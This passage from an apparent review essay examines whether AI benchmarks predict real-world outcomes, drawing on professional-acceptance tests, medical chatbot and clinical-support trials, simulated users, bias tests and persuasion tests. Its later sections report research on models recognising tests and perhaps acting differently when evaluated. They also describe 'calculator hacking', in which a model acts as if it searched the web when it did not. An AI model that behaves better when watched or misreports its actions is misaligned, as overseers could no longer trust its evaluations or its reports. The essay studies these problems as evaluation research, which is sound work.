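A larger problem is that the content and style ratings measure how closely a line resembles the script, and a good reply can differ from the script. In one conversation, a student who has just failed a maths exam asks how much money Janet has if she starts with $5, spends $3 and gets $1.50 back. The scripted assistant gives the answer and offers to explain it. The model explains each step and reaches the same answer. An annotator called the model's line reasonable but gave it 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest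 score for style. The student might well have preferred it to the scripted line. The annotators also rated GPT-3.5 above the newer GPT-4o, apparently because GPT-4o was wordier than the script writers.

UPHELD therefore gives good reason to doubt that common metrics can replace human raters of conversation. It doesn't show the kind of gap METR found, because none of its raters had to decide whether to use a reply. A metric that matched the content ratings perfectly would mostly reward a model for imitating the writer.

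### Would a professional accept the work?

Two benchmarks use a professional standard of quality as their main metric. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task includes a request and a finished piece of work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the human's without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best-scoring model in autumn 2025, to be at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time.

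OpenAI, which made GDPval, also trained a model to make the comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite this small gap, the automatic grader might rank models differently from the experts, because experts' disagreements may partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a consistent bias towards one style of document would not. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

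They also found some evidence that better prompting can narrow the gap between working output and acceptable output. GPT-5 often lost because of bad formatting. When the researchers instructed it to check its work, including by looking at images of the finished pages, and had it choose the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

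GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start, whereas people at work often have to find out what a request means. When the researchers supplied less context, the models did worse. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The experts compare two pieces of work, so their preferences don't show whether either is good enough to use. The comparisons may not have been fully blind, since Grok's work sometimes included its name.

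The Remote Labor Index comes closer to an actual decision to accept or refuse work. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development, with a median working time of 11.5 hours. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators compare each AI agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent's work counted as a success if most of the evaluators judged that it satisfied the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that "a reasonable client" would accept it.

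In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent's video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A very low score on a realistic metric can therefore change within about a year, so the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements may not be the same for today's models as for those of 2025.

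Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the work against detailed criteria for each project. But an agent could meet the criteria and still produce work below professional standards, especially in design, so they had evaluators judge each piece as a whole. FrontierCode's criteria could have the same weakness, although a project's coding conventions are probably easier to write down than the qualities of a good logo.

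The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this isn't strong evidence that their judgements were reliable, because evaluators often agree by chance when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, of the time. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, random verdicts would match only about 52% of the time, so high agreement on the newest models' work would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

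These evaluators also hadn't ordered or paid for the work. They spent about 11 minutes on each piece, whereas a client might use a floor plan for months before noticing its faults. The index excludes projects that involve teamwork or discussion with the client, so an agent can't ask what the client meant or respond to a complaint, which is how many freelancers fix a disappointing first draft. Neither benchmark follows the work after someone accepts it. A bookkeeper might approve a spreadsheet whose error appears only at the end of the tax year, and a doctor might approve medical advice that doesn't help the patient.

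## Do good answers lead to good outcomes for users?

Medical advice that any doctor would approve can still fail to help the person who receives it. They may misunderstand or doubt it, and stay at home after a chatbot has recommended a hospital. They may also follow it exactly and get no better. Evaluators can therefore measure the quality of the model's output, the decision a user makes after reading it, and the outcome for the people concerned.

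A user can make a bad decision after reading a good answer, or a good decision after reading a poor one. Suppose Ana, the project manager with a supplier waiting, gets a summary that correctly says the client has changed the order. She may skim past that line and tell the supplier to ship. With a worse summary, she might have opened the thread and found the change herself. Most of the ratings and metrics described so far, including a professional's verdict on finished work, assess the output. Decisions and outcomes take longer to measure and depend on much besides the model, so the model's effect on them is harder to detect.

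### A trial of chatbots as medical advisers

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured users' decisions in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. One scenario was about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends (University of Oxford, 2026).

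Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from that list.

Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions.

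| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming a condition than the people with a model, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 47% of the control group named one, which fits those odds. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

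The scoring may explain part of the gap in naming conditions. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model working alone can name five and so has more chances to match the doctors' list. Scoring the choice of action doesn't have this problem, because every answer was a single option. The gap there was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it wasn't statistically significant.

### Where the information was lost

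In the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. All three had exceeded 90% when given the whole scenario, so users did not pass on all the relevant information. Under 34.5% of the users' final answers contained a relevant condition, so at most about half of the people who saw one in the conversation wrote one down.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

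Users also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in users' answers, 38.7% were on the list. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users did only slightly better than chance. A metric that credited the model for mentioning the right condition would not have detected this problem.

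*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors close the "preformulation gap", its term for what gets lost before a patient has put a question into words, by taking a medical history. It cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. It also cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which the advice for borderline cases changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family played down the symptoms.

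Tools that ask the questions themselves might do better. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which patients who used a purpose-built symptom checker became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health care. Google has tested a chatbot that takes medical histories from patients. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians supervised all the conversations. No conversation met the safety criteria for stopping, but the physicians corrected or added something in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot led to better decisions.

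### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a standard benchmark would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them. In several cases, a benchmark score above 80% corresponded to a user score below 20%. Exam questions supply the relevant symptoms in medical language, so the model doesn't have to get them from a user. They also don't require anyone to act on the model's answer.

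The lack of correlation could be partly noise, since only six of the questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. But noise is a poor explanation for the gap between exam scores and users' scores, because the exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing what to do.

For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o. They told each copy to play a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the chatbots and then answer the two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

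The simulated patients' results also did not predict well which scenarios people would find difficult. A regression slope of 1 would mean that people's accuracy rose by one point for every one-point rise in the simulated patients' accuracy. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, depending on the model, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions.

### How far the result applies

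The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old. Newer models may produce better answers and questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether users would benefit. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best, o1-mini, recommended the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. But these models also predate the ones people use now, and the study had no users. The Oxford trial is therefore good evidence that users can fail to benefit from a model's knowledge, but weak evidence of how often this happens today.

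The participants were also acting out written scenarios. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the Stanford researcher Ethan Goh points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and leave more out. They might also notice symptoms that a scenario doesn't mention. Since all four groups were acting, the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the accuracy measured for any one group.

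In the University of Oxford's statement, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass. Researchers in Kenya have run such a trial, though the model's users were clinicians.

### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities run by Penda Health to work with a tool called AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51 officers). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, provide much of the care at these facilities. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, along with advice.

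The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

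Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with assistance (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The researchers also measured two earlier steps: the quality of the advice and whether the officers followed it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified only 28.4% of the time. Here too, much of the potential benefit to patients was lost because good advice wasn't fully followed.

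### Why the raw and adjusted figures differ

The odds of treatment failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. The raw odds ratio is therefore:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

A figure above 1 means more failures with AI Consult, and a figure below 1, such as the adjusted 0.77, means fewer. The adjustment accounts for the facility and the officer each patient saw, which matters because the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 585 saw one without it. At Kawangware, 329 saw an officer with it and 24 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw figures partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the use of AI Consult.

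An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with assistance | Failures without assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate with assistance is a quarter lower in each clinic but higher overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because most of the assisted patients went to clinic A, where treatment fails more often.

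Something similar probably happened in Kenya, where the estimates for 14 of the 16 facilities favoured AI Consult, although each was very imprecise. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect. But it depends on a statistical model, and the trial recorded only 196 failures, or about two per officer.

### What a null result can show

Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial doesn't establish whether AI Consult prevents treatment failures. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that this means between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

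They had designed the trial to detect a large effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Smaller effects require many more patients. If the two failure rates are p and q, the number needed is roughly proportional to:

(p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)) / (p − q)²

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 4.7 times as many patients as detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. The researchers had planned for 9,000 patients to detect the larger fall, so they would have needed about 42,000 to detect the smaller one. Simulations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 for rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, and they decided not to extend the trial.

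Officers in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and may have picked up ideas from each other, which would make AI Consult look less useful than it is.

### Clinical errors and patients' recovery

An earlier study of an almost identical tool at Penda had reported clear benefits, but mainly in physicians' reviews of visit records rather than in patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians read the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they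 weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of the patients had no follow-up data.

Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If this was a 12.7% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better. Most of the errors evidently had no effect that patients noticed within a week, though some could still matter later, such as a failure to treat high blood pressure.

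The fall in errors and the Kenyan trial's null result are compatible. Even if treatment errors caused every treatment failure, cutting errors by 12.7% would cut failures by only 12.7%. That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.87, well inside the trial's interval of 0.55 to 1.08. If errors caused half the failures, failures would fall by about 6%, which a trial of this size had almost no chance of detecting.

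The measured fall in errors may overstate the real one, because the physicians saw only the records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer can look careless to someone reading the notes. Errors in history-taking, which depend heavily on what gets written down, fell the most, by 32%. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% when GPT-4.1 rated the records and by 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because clinicians using AI Consult had already written their notes to satisfy a language model.

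Outcomes can also mislead. In the same study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients presumably wanted a medicine they didn't need and went looking for it when the clinician refused. An evaluator who counted every further visit as a failure would reward unnecessary prescriptions.

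### Simulated users as a cheaper substitute

Trials with people are slow, so many researchers have a language model play the user, as Bean and colleagues did with their simulated patients. The simulator gets a goal and some facts and writes the user's side of the conversation. In tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the goal might be to return one item from an order and exchange another. The agent under test replies and changes the records in a mock database, and a program checks whether the final records are right. Some researchers also have the simulator rate the service afterwards.

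*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tau-bench tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones.

The simulators were easier for the agent to serve than people were. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, whereas a person might first say only that they need help with a return. The agent then has to ask for the rest, and if it does this badly, a test with simulators may not show it. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or play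 users made the agent look worse than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions.

People also disagreed with tau-bench's automatic check. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Either can be wrong, because a customer may overlook a wrongly recorded refund, and later audits found faults in this version of the benchmark.

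An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, one agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across simulators. If two companies use different simulators, a nine-point difference between their agents may therefore be due mostly to the simulators.

An average can also hide large errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, people tried 18 tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, so the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the gap was much larger at some levels. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of these participants, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

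Selection probably explains part of the first difference. The researchers measured each task's difficulty by running it five times with a simulated user. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five times, which would make it look impossible. Selection explains the second difference less easily, but there were only three tasks at each level.

Simulated users also match some real users better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated users' results were further from the second group's, so a company that tested only with simulated users could miss how poorly its agent served that group.

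*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result, based on 909 conversations in which people used a model for maths tutoring or for writing a document. When the simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the human ratings on both tasks. Rank correlation measures only the order of the scores, so a simulator could rate every assistant too highly and still have a high correlation.

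A simulator can also rank two agents wrongly. Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks when customers supply every detail and 55% when it has to ask for some, while agent B completes 75% and 65%. A simulator that supplies everything will rank A higher, although B would serve real customers better. The two tau-bench comparisons can't show how often this happens, because their main results each come from a single agent.

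Making simulators more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues prompted a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some features of its conversations improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents' ranking holds. A company would still have to follow up with its own customers to learn whether they got the right refund.

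## Do artificial tests predict behaviour in realistic tasks?

Many benchmarks are much more artificial than a conversation with a simulated customer, because they replace a long task with a single question or half a sentence. Such a test can still help someone choose between models if it ranks them in roughly the same order as the realistic task would.

Researchers often measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If n models take both tests, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, then:

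rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the model ranked first of seven on a short test comes fourth on the realistic task, and the three models that overtake it each move up one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72 / 336, or 0.79.

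### Gender bias in half a sentence and in a story

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares short and realistic tests of one kind of bias, the tendency to associate occupations with men or women. It calls the short ones "trick tests" and the realistic ones RUTEd evaluations, short for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects.

In their short test, the researchers give the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and record how likely it is to continue with each of 11 male words, such as "he" or "boy", and 11 female ones. They add up the probabilities for each gender and rescale the two totals to sum to 1. They test 40 occupations, half employing mostly women and half mostly men.

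Let m and f be the male and female totals for one occupation. Let s be the total for the gender that holds most of the jobs, and a the total for the other gender. The three metrics average over the occupations:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

A high neutrality score means the model is far from neutral, despite the score's name. An invented example with two occupations shows why one metric isn't enough.

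| Invented model | m for nurse | m for carpenter | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Model A follows the stereotype for both jobs, while model B favours men for everything. They have the same neutrality score and differ only on the other two metrics.

For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, user personas (sketches of imaginary customers that product designers work with), and short paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per task and occupation. Lum and colleagues counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. If 24 of 30 stories about a nurse count as female, then f is 0.8 and m is 0.2. The study used the same occupations and the same three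 formulas as in the artificial tests.

### The short test did not predict the rankings

Seven models took both kinds of test: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and each realistic task.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
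| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12. The short test was also a poor way to pick the least biased model. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one scored as least biased on every metric in the short test. This was right for three of the nine combinations of task and metric, as many as we would expect from guessing. Among all seven models, the short test never identified the least biased one, whereas a random guess would be right about one time in seven.

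These picks are harder to interpret because the researchers treated the lowest score on skew and stereotype as the least biased, even if it was negative. A model that wrote almost only about women would therefore rank as less biased on skew than a balanced one. This rule shouldn't affect the correlations, since they compare the whole ranking.

Seven models are too few to settle the matter. When two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is about 1 / √(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models. A single correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The failure to ever pick the right model isn't strong evidence either, because nine independent random guesses among seven models would all be wrong 25% of the time. Lum and colleagues are suitably cautious, concluding that there isn't yet evidence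 to justify using the standard tests as a proxy for bias in use.

Noise also lowers correlations. If each test has some reliability between 0 and 1, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Even two tests of exactly the same thing would show a correlation of only 0.67 if their reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.9. Noise may well have lowered the correlation here. When the researchers tried ten wordings of every prompt on the Llama 2 models, the results of the short test varied more between wordings than those of the realistic tasks.

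Averaging the ten wordings sometimes helped to show which occupations a model stereotypes most. For the largest Llama 2 model, the correlation between the short test and the personas rose from 0.16 to 0.80, and for the English exercises it rose from 0.27 to 0.82. For bedtime stories it fell from 0.14 to −0.20. These results suggest that some of the short test's failure comes from relying on one half-sentence. However, they compare occupations within one model, so they don't show that better wording would make the test rank models correctly.

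### The realistic tasks disagreed too

GPT-4 and Mixtral also did the realistic tasks, but not the short test, because their developers don't give researchers the probabilities it requires. Across all nine models, the average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises.

This limits how well any single test could predict bias across the three tasks. If three tasks have an average correlation of c with one another, no test can have an average correlation with them above √((1 + 2c) / 3). Here c is about 0.09, so the maximum is about 0.63. The exact figure is uncertain because there are so few models, but if bias varies this much between uses, a better general test would solve only part of the problem.

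It also means that a realistic test doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in another realistic task. Lum and colleagues didn't validate their own tasks for realism, and they advise English teachers worried about gender balance to test the exercises they intend to use.

### Do larger comparisons agree?

The models in the RUTEd study are old, but newer research also finds that bias tests disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Companies often report this score as the only bias result for a new model, so buyers may learn more about the model's reasoning than about its bias.

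*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned BBQ's multiple-choice questions into story openings for models to continue, and found that the two formats gave inconsistent results. One explanation, from *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), is that developers calibrate safety training to the patterns that benchmarks test most often, so a model can look unbiased on a familiar task and still stereotype on another.

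The problem extends beyond bias. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automatic tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models, following advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

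This is partly because some models refuse some tasks, especially manipulative ones such as playing a con artist. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, which lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. A low score can therefore mean a model is bad at persuading people or that it declined to try. Since all nine tests were automatic, the study can't show which of them, if any, predicts how well a model persuades real people.

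### Can models recognise a test?

An artificial test can also mislead if its subject recognises it as a test. People often behave differently when they know a researcher is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. If a model does the same, its test results may not predict its behaviour in use, even if every test item is a task that users bring to it.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. They asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result in that study was an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 for agent transcripts. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

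Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on a newer set of 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model they tested did best. They also found two ways in which such measurements can go wrong:

- Questions that reveal the ability well in one model may work badly in another. Using one fixed set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.
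- Models were less likely to mistake a real conversation for a test if a Claude model had written the replies. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, so evaluators who mix transcripts from several models may partly measure reactions to writing style.

Asking the model directly, as these studies do, shows what it can recognise but not whether it would notice a test unprompted. Counting how often models mention a test can miss cases where a model recognises the test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of such unstated recognition inside six open models. They recorded each model's internal activity for 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity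 between the two to classify other prompts as tests or real requests. At the best layer of each model, this gave an AUROC above 0.7. Yet when the models answered prompts from an honesty test, an LLM judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

Counting mentions therefore probably misses some cases. But the internal signal may not always mean that the model recognised a test, since the real and test prompts also differed in subject and style. Reporting only the best layer also makes the signal look stronger than it is.

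### Does recognition change what models do?

A model could recognise an exam question and still answer it as it would for a student. To test whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers can strengthen or weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested while keeping the prompt the same. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is better evidence than comparing models that mention a test with models that don't, because those models may differ in other ways. However, a strong intervention can disrupt a model more generally. At some settings, Heidari and colleagues got only empty replies from one model.

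*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A good result on such a test could therefore overstate how well the model behaves in use. Tests can also understate it, since a model may misbehave in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences.

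### Making the test harder to recognise

A test can look artificial because of its setting or because of the task itself. The UK AI Security Institute separated the two in a test of whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a coding assistant, to make the setting realistic. The institute had models do ordinary tasks in this setting, taken from its own staff's use of Claude Code. It then showed models one of these transcripts next to a real one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

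The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, so a realistic setting doesn't disguise an unusual task. Souly and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour in the test may still be representative if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use. But models probably don't yet do many of these high-stakes tasks outside tests, so there is little real behaviour to compare with the test results.

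OpenAI has tried to take both the setting and the task from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with real ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that identifies the user. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is their forecast of its rate after release.

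To see whether these simulated conversations looked like tests, researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and its rate for the simulated ones was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

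When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI also tests for some kinds of prohibited content with prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For these kinds of content, the new method was right 92% of the time, while forecasts based on those prompts were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the new method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

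The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product rather than to changes in what users asked, so using real conversations in the test was not enough to prevent these errors.

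The method also covers only the next reply, so the user can't respond to what the new model writes. And it can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one.

### When simple tests do predict

Simple tests have sometimes been good predictors of more realistic results. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 standard benchmark scores with the preferences of more than 2,000 paid raters. The raters read over 13,000 pairs of conversations on everyday topics such as recipes and career advice, one with a Llama 2 model and one with GPT-3.5, and said which they preferred. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these preferences. The main exceptions were safety and prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers,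 where models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings.

The study included only four models, all from the Llama 2 family, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models usually do better at most things, so almost any two measures of ability would put these four in a similar order. Two unrelated rankings of four models also have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests whether a model can learn how an artificial environment works by interacting with it. Scores on AutumnBench had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.26 with scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper's explanation is that programming, unlike competition maths, also requires learning how a system responds to changes. This is plausible, but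 the comparison probably covers fewer than ten models, judging by the reported significance level. SWE-bench Verified is also only partly realistic, as the maintainers' reviews showed.

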